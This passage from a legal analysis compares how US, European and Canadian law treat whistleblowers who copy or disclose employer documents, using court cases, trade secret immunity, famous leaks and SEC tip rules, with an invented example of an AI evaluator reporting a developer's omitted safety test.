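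| Quinlan (2010) | 1,800 pages, then one appraisal | Her lawyers | Employee won | Law protected the appraisal's use in the lawsuit, though not the copying |
| Cafasso (2011) | Almost 11 gigabytes | Government investigators, by her account | Employee liable for breach of contract | Indiscriminate copying |
| Vannoy (2011) | Company files, one with about 1,600 Social Security numbers | His own email account | Board ordered a hearing | Unresolved facts about the information and how he got it |
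| Saavedra (2015) | 367 student records, 69 of them originals | Her lawyer | Indictment stood | *Quinlan* does not cover criminal law |
| Erhart (2017) | Bank files | Regulators; some to his mother | Defence survived until trial | He gave reasons for what he selected |

Courts look at how the employee got the documents, who received them and whether they were relevant to the alleged wrong. Relevance seems to matter most. Niswander lost over files that she admitted did not support the pay claim, and Cafasso could not show that she had considered relevance. Neither list of factors mentions quantity. Quinlan won after copying 1,800 pages, and the court in *Cafasso* objected at least as much to how she chose the files as to how many she took.

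Courts agree less about disclosure to lawyers. The court in Kempcke's case gave him considerable credit for going only to his lawyer. In Watkins v. Ford (2005), which Gilman describes, an employee also gave confidential staff profiles only to his lawyer. He said he had found them in a book left out in the open with no confidentiality marking. The trial court still called his conduct wrongful and said he should have obtained the profiles through legal channels.

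Courts also differ on how much it matters that the employee had another way to preserve the evidence. Judge McKeague, who sat on the *Niswander* panel, wrote that an employee who can preserve the evidence without breaking company policy must do so, and that a court then has no need to balance competing interests. Gilman replied in a separate opinion that he was unwilling to rule out protection just because an alternative existed, since an employee who reasonably believes that she is suffering discrimination might take confidential papers to a lawyer for advice. The facts did not require the court to choose between these views.

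### Is balancing better than a fixed rule?

Justice Barry Albin dissented in both New Jersey cases, objecting that nobody can predict how a court will weigh the seven factors. He wrote in *Saavedra* that employees need standards they can understand when they decide what to do, and that the existing law had them "playing Russian roulette with their careers or their liberty". He pointed out that the same person might win millions in a discrimination lawsuit and go to prison for taking the evidence.

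He proposed a simpler rule, under which an employee could take a confidential document to an appropriate authority only if it "clearly indicates" that the employer was breaking the law. She might also keep a document that she reasonably believed the employer was about to destroy or alter. Once her lawsuit was under way, she could not take any documents unless she reasonably feared they would be destroyed.

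The complaint that outcomes are hard to predict is well founded. Kempcke and Watkins both said they had come across the papers without prying, and both gave them only to a lawyer, yet one won and the other lost. A careful lawyer could explain the difference afterwards, for example by pointing out that Watkins took the profiles well before he brought any claim, but would have struggled to advise either man beforehand.

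Albin's rule would be easier to apply, but less so than it seems, because deciding whether a document "clearly indicates" illegality takes judgment, often a lawyer's. The rule also works badly when the proof is a pattern across many documents. Many salary records together suggested that Curtiss-Wright was underpaying women, but Quinlan might not have been able to point to any single page that clearly showed discrimination. McKeague's rule has a similar weakness, since an employee can nearly always write a note, but a company can deny a note more easily than its own document.

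The choice of rule would have made no difference to most of these employees, since Cafasso, Niswander and O'Day would have lost under any of them. Balancing matters for an employee like Quinlan, who took relevant material and showed it only to her lawyers, and it seems the fairer method in such cases. Courts could remove some of the uncertainty by always protecting certain conduct and balancing only the rest. For example, they could always protect an employee who gives a lawyer or regulator a plainly relevant document that reached her through her ordinary work, though none of these decisions goes that far.

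Most of the case law also assumes that the employee is suing someone, so judges can tell her to wait and get the documents through discovery. A person who reports a danger to a regulator may never sue. Her alternative to copying a document is to tell the regulator what to ask for and hope that it asks before the document disappears.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example works in California, copies the dated results table, sends it to the state Attorney General and is fired for the copying. No court there would have to follow *Niswander* or *Quinlan*, but most of their factors would favour her. She had access to the table through her work, she sent it to an official whom SB 53 names, and it is central to her complaint without exposing anyone's private life. But she broke the developer's rules on copying, and she could have described the table from memory and told the Attorney General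 when the test ran. For McKeague, those points would probably be enough to decide against her. Her best reply would be a specific reason to fear that the developer would alter or delete the table. The emails about the release are also central, but any legal advice in them would count strongly against her. The transcripts and code are harder to justify, because they are more sensitive and the table already shows the result. Copying the user chat logs would put her in much the same position as Saavedra with the student records, and copying the model weights would be very hard to defend under any of the factors. If she downloaded the whole evaluation folder without opening the files, the developer's lawyers would cite *Cafasso*.

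## How far does trade secret immunity protect a whistleblower?

When judges weigh six or seven factors, an employee can't know in advance whether she may hand over a file. Congress tried to remove that uncertainty for one kind of claim when it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court, but it also makes whistleblowers immune from trade secret claims if they disclose the secrets through certain confidential channels.

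### What the statute requires

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code removes civil and criminal liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for disclosing a trade secret. Outside court filings, the immunity covers only confidential disclosures to an attorney or a government official, made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Posting a file online doesn't count as disclosing it in confidence. The whistleblower can disclose it to a federal, state or local official "directly or indirectly", for instance by having her lawyer pass it on. An older exception in the same chapter covered only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the violation. Congress deleted that wording in 2016, so a whistleblower who picks the wrong agency should still be immune. The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to a foreign regulator or an independent AI expert.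 The statute doesn't specify whether a lawyer who can't interpret a technical file may show it to an expert.

The whistleblower doesn't have to be right about the violation. The statute doesn't even require her suspicion to be reasonable, though a court would probably be reluctant to accept a far-fetched one.

Under a separate rule for court filings, anyone may include a trade secret in a complaint or other court document filed under seal, which keeps it from the public. This rule applies whatever the person's purpose, but only in a lawsuit or other proceeding. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, if she files any document containing it under seal and does not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

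Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements made or updated since the Act took effect. Under the U.S. Code, a company cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) from an employee it didn't notify. Contractors and consultants count as employees here, so the rule can cover outside testers.

### Why the statute sets no limit on volume

Congress based the trade secret immunity on an early draft of an article by Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley. The article, *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017), proposed an exception for sealed disclosures to trusted intermediaries.

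Before the Act, courts sometimes excused a whistleblower who disclosed a trade secret in the public interest, depending on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person had acquired the secret. In *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), Menell called this test "murky" and wrote that more and more companies were suing whistleblowers, and even their lawyers, for breaking nondisclosure agreements. An employee would probably have to consult a lawyer to find out whether the exception covered her, and doing so could itself increase her legal exposure.

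Menell's solution relies on the recipients to keep the secret. The government holds officials strictly accountable for releasing trade secrets without authorization, and lawyers have a professional duty to keep their clients' confidences. A secret that reaches only these people remains secret, so competitors gain nothing from the disclosure. On this reasoning, who receives the material matters much more than how many pages they receive. Menell later objected to courts requiring whistleblowers to show that they had provided only "relevant" information, because a layperson can't reliably judge relevance before an investigation.

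The argument is persuasive for price lists and customer contracts. It is weaker for model weights or instructions for making a pathogen, because it deals mainly with the owner's commercial loss. If hackers stole those instructions from a regulator's computers, the theft could harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute, not just the company that owned them.

### Who has to prove that the immunity applies

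The first reported ruling on the immunity went against the employee. Timothy Loftus was director of disability insurance benefits at Unum, an American insurer. In September 2016, Unum's in-house lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Later that week, he took several boxes of documents and a laptop after office hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his lawyer, who told Unum that they might be evidence in government inquiries and that Loftus had wanted to prevent their destruction. Unum sued him, and he asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claims, arguing that he was immune.

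In December 2016, Judge Timothy Hillman refused to accept the immunity defence at the outset. An employer's lawyers explain in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* that he treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. Courts can usually accept such a defence that early only if the facts supporting it are already clear, and here they weren't. Hillman did not know what was in the boxes, whether Loftus had given everything to his lawyer or whether he planned to use the documents for anything else. Loftus also hadn't filed a lawsuit that the documents might support. The judge ordered him and his lawyer to deliver all of the documents to the court, destroy their copies and say whether anyone else had received any. Loftus could not give the documents to a third party without the court's permission. The case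 closed less than three months later, according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

Menell criticized the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He noted that most whistleblower cases begin before any lawsuit is filed, and that the order presumably stopped Loftus from going to the government. He compared immunity to a vaccine because it is supposed to prevent a lawsuit rather than remedy one. He argued that once an employee swears that she disclosed the documents only to a lawyer or official, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation, the company should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary.

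Menell's approach fits the word "immunity" better, since an employee who must fight a long lawsuit to establish her protection has already lost much of its value. But the statute doesn't say who has the burden of proof, and a company can hardly prove what is in boxes it can't open. According to WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024), courts have since regularly required the employee to prove she is immune.

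Wendy Christian defeated a trade secret claim in 2018 because her purpose in disclosing the documents was already on record. She had sued her former employer, Lannett, for sex and disability discrimination, and during discovery she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents, which she had given to her lawyers. Lannett countersued over trade secrets. The judge dismissed that claim because Christian's only disclosure since the Act took effect was to her own lawyers, under a court order, in a lawsuit about specific alleged violations of law. Lannett also complained that she had disclosed material to her husband. Spouses are not on the list of protected recipients, but that disclosure could not support a claim because it happened in 2013, before the Act.

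The employee in *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) took a laptop without authorization and forwarded confidential information to her personal email account. The judge would not grant immunity at the outset because the company's complaint didn't establish that she had acted only as a whistleblower. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, a guide for companies, reviewed four early cases. It found that only Christian had won immunity at the outset and only she had gone to court before the company did. The guide advises companies to sue first, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally has to rely on the plaintiff's version of events.

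That advice failed in an Ohio case. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with financial-reporting rules. In 2020, the indictment of the speaker of the Ohio House implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files (after Clearsulting had fired him, according to the companies) and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies sued first, but they attached to their complaint a letter in which Pircio's lawyer stated that he had shared the files only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the trade secret claims based on the letter, since the companies had alleged nothing that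 contradicted it.

### Does "solely" limit how much a person can disclose?

"Solely" describes the purpose of a disclosure, so a person could send a thousand irrelevant pages and still have a proper purpose. But judges treat the contents as evidence of the purpose, and some have refused to dismiss cases early because much of the material seemed irrelevant.

Christopher Young worked for Argos, a concrete company. According to Argos, he secretly printed and photographed documents, recorded private conversations and took papers from his personnel file. In 2013 he filed a sealed whistleblower lawsuit accusing Argos of price fixing. Federal and state authorities investigated but declined to take up the case, and he dropped it in 2016. Argos fired him around that time, and he joined a competitor. Two years later Argos sued him and the competitor over trade secrets. Young replied that he had given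 the documents to his lawyer to prepare the price-fixing case. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss the claim because Argos alleged that much of what he took had nothing to do with price fixing.

In its *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020), the law firm Berman Fink Van Horn considers the ruling sound on the facts before the judge. But it warns that if a company can defeat the immunity just by alleging that some of the documents were irrelevant, whistleblowers will still have to defend against the retaliatory lawsuits that Congress meant to prevent. Because Argos waited so long to sue, the firm suspects that its lawsuit may have been retaliatory.

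In October 2023, a federal judge in Missouri reasoned similarly in *Thermo Fisher v. Arthur*, writing that an employee could not claim immunity for keeping thousands of documents "when arguably only a fraction of those may have any merit" as evidence of lawbreaking. The ruling concerned what Arthur had kept, and the statute covers only disclosure, so the judge might have reached the same result without considering whether the documents were relevant.

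Calabrese gave "solely" a narrower role in Pircio's case. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting argued that discovery might reveal other motives, but Calabrese called this speculation. He added that impure motives would not change the result when the companies did not allege that Pircio had disclosed the files more widely than the statute allows. On this reading, a grudge against the employer would not by itself defeat immunity, but using the secrets to compete with it could. Calabrese contrasted Pircio's case with *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, a Utah case in which the court accepted immunity for disclosures to counsel and the Justice Department but not for allegedly using the same information to solicit patients.

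Calabrese's reading is closer to Menell's reasoning, because a secret is equally safe with an official whether or not the person who sent it was angry. If other courts follow Argos and Thermo Fisher instead, "solely" will become an implicit relevance test, which is still easier to pass than a necessity test. None of these courts based its ruling on whether fewer relevant documents would have been enough, so a second or third document proving the same point should do no harm. Irrelevant documents could prevent early dismissal of the case against a whistleblower, even if she proves at trial that she is immune.

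### Taking the documents

Under the statute, the immunity covers "disclosure" and does not excuse other unlawful acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The neighbouring section on trade secret theft lists copying, downloading and photographing separately from communicating a secret. Congress did not use those three terms in the immunity, which suggests that it meant to leave copying out.

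Calabrese rejected that argument, at least for trade secret claims. A company can sue someone for acquiring a secret only if they used "improper means", which the Act says includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting alleged that Pircio had exceeded his authorized access, which is not on that list. Calabrese also thought it could be nonsensical to make a whistleblower immune for giving a file to the government but liable for acquiring it.

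The result is sensible, but the reasoning may not protect the next employee. The word "includes" suggests the list is incomplete, and the judge noted that the companies had not alleged theft, so another employer could allege it. Hillman thought Unum was likely to win its separate claim for conversion because Loftus had removed the documents without permission. In Bodor's case, the judge allowed a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, to proceed. Calabrese dismissed such a claim against Pircio because he did not think the law covered Pircio's alleged conduct.

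### Claims and dangers outside the immunity

A breach of contract claim doesn't arise under "trade secret law", so by the Act's wording, an immune employee could still owe damages for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. Menell had expected the exception to assure employees they could consult a lawyer without breaching these agreements, but the text doesn't go that far. Calabrese did dismiss part of the contract claim against Pircio, keeping only breaches unrelated to the trade secret and computer-misuse laws. He then declined to decide the remaining state-law claims, which left the companies free to bring them again elsewhere.

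People who go to the press also risk contract claims. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes the case of Joshua Callington, who inspected suppliers' working conditions for the auditing company UL. He was a named source in a 2023 *New York Times* article about auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. UL found that he had moved more than 76,000 documents to his own accounts and given the newspaper an unknown number of them. It fired him and sued for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, among other things. Callington asked Judge Andrea Wood to strike out the case under an Oregon law against lawsuits that punish public speech. In August 2025 the judge agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, but held that laws protecting reports to the government did not excuse him from his confidentiality agreements when he went to a newspaper. The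 decision was not about section 1833(b), but that section doesn't list journalists as permitted recipients either.

The most serious gap for AI safety is that the immunity protects only someone who suspects a violation of law. An engineer may learn that a model can help plan a terrorist attack, but know that no statute forbids her company to release it. If she sends the test results to a federal official in confidence, the immunity does not protect her, even if the danger is great and she chose the documents carefully. Menell designed the immunity to help the government enforce the law, so it does little for someone warning that the law is inadequate. The EU's trade secrets exception also covers misconduct and wrongdoing, and some proposed AI whistleblower laws would narrow the American gap.

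The evaluator's immunity in the invented case therefore depends on what she suspects. If leaving out the failed test broke SB 53, she can give the results table to the California Attorney General in confidence without trade secret liability. The same is true of the emails and probably of relevant transcripts and code, although the immunity would not settle a dispute over whether the emails are legally privileged. The Attorney General is an eligible recipient under the statute, but if the evaluator sent the model weights, she would struggle to convince a judge that she did so solely to report a missing test result. The chat logs raise privacy claims that the immunity doesn't cover, and the developer could still sue her for breach of contract over anything she copied. If the omission broke no law but she honestly suspected that it did, she should still be immune, because the statute requires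 only a suspected violation. But if she knew that SB 53 didn't apply to the developer and suspected no other violation, the immunity would not cover even the one-page results table.

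## Does it matter how much was taken?

The number of documents taken rarely decided the American cases, but most of those employees gave their documents to lawyers or officials. Journalists have no duty to keep such documents confidential, so quantity might matter more when an employee goes to the press. The LuxLeaks affair allows an unusually direct comparison, because two employees of the same firm leaked to the same journalist and the same courts tried them together. One leaked documents in bulk, and the other leaked only sixteen.

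### Two leaks from one firm

The accounting firm PwC helped multinational companies obtain tax rulings in Luxembourg, which are advance agreements on how the authorities will tax a planned transaction. The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) recounts that in October 2010, the day before he left PwC, an auditor named Antoine Deltour copied 45,000 pages, by the firm's count. About 20,000 of those pages were tax documents, which filled 538 folders of rulings. The following summer he gave the tax documents to a journalist, Édouard Perrin, who had asked for them, and a French television programme used them in May 2012.

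Raphaël Halet, who handled tax returns at PwC, saw the programme and offered Perrin more documents. Late in 2012 he passed on fourteen tax returns and two covering letters by attaching them to draft emails in an account they shared. In November 2014 a consortium of investigative journalists put Halet's documents and the earlier ones online.

A Luxembourg court convicted Deltour and Halet in June 2016 of offences including theft, computer fraud and breach of professional secrecy. It gave Deltour a suspended twelve-month prison sentence and a €1,500 fine, and Halet a suspended nine-month sentence and a €1,000 fine. It acquitted Perrin.

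On appeal in 2017, Deltour did better than Halet. The judges accepted that he was a whistleblower when he gave the documents to Perrin, but not when he copied them, because he did not yet intend to make them public. Luxembourg's highest court rejected this distinction in January 2018. It reasoned that whistleblower protection would be ineffective if it covered handing documents over but not taking them, which is almost the reverse of what the Australian court decided in Richard Boyle's case. The appeal court then accepted Deltour's defence for the tax documents and acquitted him of every offence connected with them, even though he had copied some internal training documents at the same time. He remained convicted only for copying the training documents, and the court imposed no sentence for that.

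Halet was still fined €1,000. The prosecutor acknowledged that Halet had handed over far fewer documents than Deltour, but argued that they were of limited relevance and that he had other ways to speak out. The appeal court agreed about their relevance, saying that the tax returns did not illustrate the rulings and contained nothing "essential, new and previously unknown". Halet knew from the television programme that the public debate had already begun, and in effect Deltour's much larger leak had made his look unnecessary.

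### The six criteria

Halet then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Luxembourg had violated his freedom of expression. A panel of seven judges ruled against him in 2021. In 2023 the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen that hears the court's most important cases, ruled for him by twelve votes to five.

The court used six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a case about a press officer in the prosecution service who gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference. The Grand Chamber refined some of the criteria and applied them to Halet as follows:

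1. **The channel.** An employee should normally report internally or to an authority before going public. But PwC's tax work was legal and was its ordinary business, so complaining to a manager would have achieved nothing. Going to the media was acceptable.
2. **Authenticity.** A whistleblower must check the information as far as circumstances allow, though an honest mistake need not cost her protection. Nobody disputed that Halet's documents were genuine.
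3. **Good faith.** The court considers motive, which is irrelevant under the EU Directive. Halet had not acted for profit or to harm PwC.
4. **The public interest in the information.** This is strongest when the information concerns unlawful conduct. It is weaker for conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and weaker still for matters that merely cause controversy about whether the public is being harmed.
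5. **The harm.** Earlier rulings had looked at harm to the employer. The Grand Chamber added harm to other people and to the public interest, which here meant PwC's clients, professional secrecy and the prevention of theft.
6. **The severity of the sanction.** Even a small criminal fine can discourage other whistleblowers, and Halet had also lost his job.

The list doesn't mention quantity, although a court could consider it when assessing the harm or the public interest. Halet's case depended on those two criteria. The Grand Chamber held that information can serve the public interest even when a debate is already under way, because someone may have to raise the alarm several times before the authorities act. Halet had chosen documents about companies that the public would recognise. The Luxembourg judges had held this against him, but the Grand Chamber saw some merit in it. Tax rulings are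 hard for non-specialists to follow, but any taxpayer can understand a tax return, especially one from a famous company. As for the harm, PwC had a difficult year but then grew.

The majority was right to drop the requirement that the information be new. Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German group that intervened in the case, pointed out that such a requirement makes courts assess a disclosure in hindsight instead of from the whistleblower's position at the time. It would also penalise whistleblowers who corroborate an earlier leak, even though a company can dismiss one leaker as confused or malicious more easily than two.

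Four of the dissenting judges said in a joint opinion that Halet wanted to take part in the revelations but "had little to offer". They objected more broadly to the third kind of public interest, information that merely causes controversy. They thought it so vague that it could cover a leader's health or a politician's bank balance, which professional secrecy exists to protect. They also found it surprising that the majority could weigh several kinds of harm and still decide for Halet, when the Luxembourg courts had found against him after counting only the harm to PwC.

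The complaint about vagueness is hard to dismiss. The dissenters considered the tax practices legal but reprehensible, so they saw no need for the third category. The legal academics Andreadakis and Kafteranis welcome the judgment in their commentary, *Halet v Luxembourg*, but read it as protecting Halet under that category. If lawyers can't agree on how to classify the leading case even after the judgment, an employee will struggle to classify her own documents before disclosing them. Halet received €15,000 in damages and €40,000 towards his costs, and Andreadakis and Kafteranis doubt that this made up for almost ten years of litigation and the damage to his career.

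### Four American leaks

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent WikiLeaks more than 700,000 files in 2010. They included military logs from two wars, about 250,000 diplomatic cables and a video of a helicopter attack that killed civilians. She told her court-martial that she had expected the cables to embarrass the United States but not to damage it. But she could have read only a small fraction of them, and in 2011 WikiLeaks published them all without removing the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats. A military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her of most of the other charges, including several under the Espionage Act, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017, after about seven years in custody.

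The size of Edward Snowden's leak is disputed. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about its surveillance programmes in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later said he had taken about 1.5 million documents. Snowden has said officials greatly exaggerate the number. The NSA's director at the time estimated that he had shared between 50,000 and 200,000 with reporters. Snowden said he had carefully evaluated each document he disclosed, and he left it to the journalists to decide what to publish. The committee, however, said most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Prosecutors charged him with theft and two Espionage Act offences, but he went to Russia and has not stood trial.

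The first article based on Snowden's documents relied on a single court order, which required a telephone company to give the NSA its customers' call records. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the call-records programme. One document was therefore enough to reveal probably the clearest illegality in the collection, which makes the rest harder to justify as necessary. But the order covered only one company and did not reveal the other programmes that later articles described.

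In 2017 Reality Winner, a translator working for an NSA contractor, leaked a single classified report, a few pages long, on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She printed it and mailed it to *The Intercept*, a news website, without removing anything. The website left out some details at the government's request when it published the report. Winner pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act and received 63 months in prison, which prosecutors described as the longest sentence a federal court had imposed for leaking to the media.

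Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, disclosed a single fact. His job was to fly armed on passenger flights to prevent hijackings. Justia's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) explains that in 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then a few days later cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas by text message. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal. The Government Accountability Project's *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins 7-2 Supreme Court Victory* (2015) reports that he complained to his supervisor and to an investigator in the inspector general's office, who both agreed with him but advised him to keep quiet. The group, which firmly supports him, says he then told a reporter and the agency reversed the decision within 24 hours of the story. Three years later the TSA identified him and fired him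 for disclosing sensitive security information.

The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean in 2015. American law protects federal employees who reveal a serious danger to public safety, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015) explains that the justices did not count regulations as "law" for this purpose. The statute behind the regulations only authorised the agency to write them. Two justices dissented on that last point, and Justice Sotomayor observed that revealing where air marshals are can be dangerous.

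That danger had little to do with how much MacLean disclosed. A hijacker who learned that the marshals had left the Las Vegas flights would have needed nothing else from the TSA's files. He got his job back and a judge recognised him as a whistleblower, but the TSA dismissed him again in March 2019 over allegations that included inappropriate posts on a message board. Government Executive's *TSA Air Marshal Whistleblower Fired for Second Time* (2019) reported that MacLean considered this retaliation too.

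### Laws that count, and one that does not

Manning, Snowden and Winner all faced charges under the Espionage Act of 1917, which is separate from the economic espionage law on trade secrets. The Act makes it a crime to give national defence information to someone who isn't entitled to receive it. The section that prosecutors use most often against leakers carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. The Act has no public-interest defence, so a defendant cannot win an acquittal by showing that she revealed a crime, chose the documents carefully or disclosed only one. She can raise these points at sentencing.

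The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles, propose a different approach. Twenty-two organisations helped to draft these non-binding recommendations for governments. Principle 40 would protect an official who goes public with evidence of wrongdoing if she disclosed only "the amount of information that was reasonably necessary" to bring it to light and reasonably believed that the public interest outweighed the harm. She must normally have tried an official channel first, but there are exceptions, for example if she reasonably fears that someone will destroy the evidence.

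Under a note to the principles, an official who discloses irrelevant documents along with relevant ones keeps her protection against retaliation unless the harm from disclosure outweighs any public interest in it. The EU Directive makes no such allowance for harmless surplus material. An official who fails to meet these conditions could still raise a public-interest defence under Principle 43, where the extent of the disclosure is one of five factors. The principles set no limit on how much she may disclose to an independent oversight body.

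Canada has put a similar defence into binding law. The Government of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* applies to intelligence staff and others whom the government has permanently bound to secrecy. They face up to 14 years in prison for revealing secrets such as the identity of an intelligence source or plans for a military operation. Under section 15, a person can avoid conviction by proving that she acted in the public interest, and the court has to work through the defence in steps:

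1. She must have acted to reveal a crime under federal law that she reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while working for the government.
2. She must first have taken her concern to the head of her department, or to the Deputy Attorney General if that was not reasonably practical. If she got no response within a reasonable time, she must also have tried the national security review agency and waited for its response. The court skips this step if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.
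3. The public interest in disclosure must outweigh the public interest in secrecy. The court considers seven factors, and the first is whether she disclosed "no more than is reasonably necessary" to reveal the crime or stop it.

The second step also has a rule about quantity, but it guards against disclosing too little. When she goes to the authorities, she must give them "all relevant information" in her possession. An official who cautiously gave her department a one-page summary, then gave a newspaper the document that proved it, might lose the defence because she had told her department too little. The rule makes sense because officials can't fix a problem if they have seen only part of the evidence, and they can be trusted with secrets that a newspaper can't.

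Few of the American leakers would have reached the third step. Winner leaked a single document, but it would have failed at the first step because it described a foreign government's hacking, not a crime by American officials. Manning sent hundreds of thousands of files to WikiLeaks without first raising the matter through official channels. MacLean would have had the best chance, because he believed the cancellation was illegal, complained internally and feared that people would die.

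### Did volume decide these cases?

The amount of material disclosed did not decide who won. Deltour gave Perrin hundreds of folders and won almost completely in Luxembourg, while Halet lost there over sixteen documents. Reality Winner went to prison for disclosing one report. MacLean disclosed a single fact and won, but the Supreme Court would presumably have ruled against him if Congress had banned the disclosure in the statute itself, even though the text message and the danger would have been the same.

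The type of law explains the outcomes better than the amount taken. In LuxLeaks, Deltour and Halet could rely on freedom of expression, so judges weighed the public interest against the harm. MacLean could rely on a whistleblower statute. Manning and Winner had no comparable defence, and prosecutors in an Espionage Act case do not have to prove that a leak damaged the country. The recipient also mattered, because giving the same papers to a cleared inspector general would not normally have been a crime under the Act.

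Volume probably affects the punishment. Prosecutors can bring more charges when there are more documents, and Manning's sentence was almost seven times as long as Winner's. The comparison is imprecise, since Manning was a soldier tried in a military court and Winner had a plea agreement, but the difference in scale probably played some part. A large leak is also more likely to contain something harmful that the leaker never noticed. Both effects are good reasons to take less, even where the law has no necessity test.

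### The case for taking a lot

Some wrongdoing is visible only across many documents. A spokesman can call one favorable tax ruling for a company an exception, but hundreds of such rulings show a policy. Joyce Quinlan's 1,800 pages also showed a pattern. More recently, Frances Haugen chose breadth when she copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents.

A whistleblower who selects documents also risks being accused of cherry-picking. If an employee hands over the five worst emails from a year of correspondence, her employer will say that the other thousand give a different picture, and she can't prove otherwise without them. Halet faced criticism for how he selected documents, even though he took very little. Someone who copies a complete series, such as every inspection report from one factory, can answer that charge because she did not choose which reports to leave out.

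These arguments justify taking a complete set of relevant records, but not everything within reach. They would not have helped Mary Cafasso, who copied folders without reading them, and they do not cover Deltour's training documents, which added nothing to the story about tax rulings. The arguments are also stronger for giving material to a regulator or a careful journalist than for publishing it. The recipient can look for the pattern in the full set and then release only what demonstrates it. This depends on the recipient keeping control of the rest, which WikiLeaks failed to do.

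In the invented example, the developer could explain away one missing test as an oversight or a faulty run. If the evaluator also has the results tables for the developer's last six models, and every failed biological test is missing from the published reports, an innocent explanation is much harder to believe. That is a good reason to send a regulator all six tables. They might run to a hundred pages without containing any weapon instructions or private conversations, while one page of a test transcript could contain a usable step towards a weapon.

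## What makes a tip good enough for a regulator to act on?

A tip is actionable if it is specific and credible enough for a regulator to open an inquiry or use its legal powers. It need not contain any company documents. The official who reads the evaluator's message has to decide whether to call her, and later perhaps whether to open an investigation and order the developer to produce its records. Her tip has to justify only the next of these steps, and the official can take that step without deciding whether the developer broke the law. If she sends all six results tables, she has probably sent more than the regulator needs to get started.

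That matters for any necessity test, because if a regulator can obtain the emails itself, the developer's lawyers will argue that the whistleblower didn't need to hand them over. The strength of that argument depends on what regulators ask for and what they do with it.

### How a tip becomes an investigation

The SEC, which enforces American securities law, has published unusually detailed rules for whistleblowers. It received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

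The SEC requires little information to file a tip. A person must name at least one subject, which can be just a website or a social media account, and describe the alleged wrongdoing, according to the agency's privacy assessment of its tip system. Uploading documents is optional. Staff then evaluate the tip and look for links to other cases. Judging by the National Archives' description of the files, they either refer the tip or record why they closed it.

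If a tip looks promising, staff can question the tipster and ask the company to hand over documents voluntarily. They need a formal order of investigation to issue a subpoena. In March 2025 the commissioners took back the power to approve these orders from the head of enforcement, so more people had to find a tip persuasive before it could lead to a subpoena.

The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* warns that staff generally can't comment on what they do with a tip, so someone who sends a short first message and waits for questions may not know whether the SEC has closed the file or is building a case.

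### Specific, credible and timely

The SEC's best-known standard for tips comes from its reward rules, under which it pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. Under Rule 21F-4(c), a person can qualify if her information was "sufficiently specific, credible, and timely" to make staff open or reopen an investigation, start an examination, or look into new conduct in an existing one. The SEC must then win a case based at least partly on that conduct.

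The rule doesn't define "specific," "credible" or "timely," but their practical meaning is fairly clear. A specific tip contains something that staff can check, such as a date or a transaction. A credible tip explains how the whistleblower knows. A timely tip arrives while the evidence still exists and the SEC can still sue. The SEC applies the standard in hindsight to tips that led to successful cases, so a tip doesn't have to meet it to be submitted.

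A reward is harder to get if the authorities are already investigating the conduct, because the new information must have "significantly contributed" to the success of the case. A second employee who reports the same problem may therefore need to provide more information than the first did.

The SEC's *Form TCR*, the paper version of its tip form, gives a good idea of what staff want. The main questions ask the tipster to:

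- state all the relevant facts and explain why they amount to a violation;
- describe the supporting materials she has, and the "availability and location" of any that she doesn't have;
- explain how and from whom she got the information, identifying anything that came from a lawyer or from a conversation with a lawyer present;
- identify any documents that could reveal who she is.

She must also declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of her knowledge and belief.

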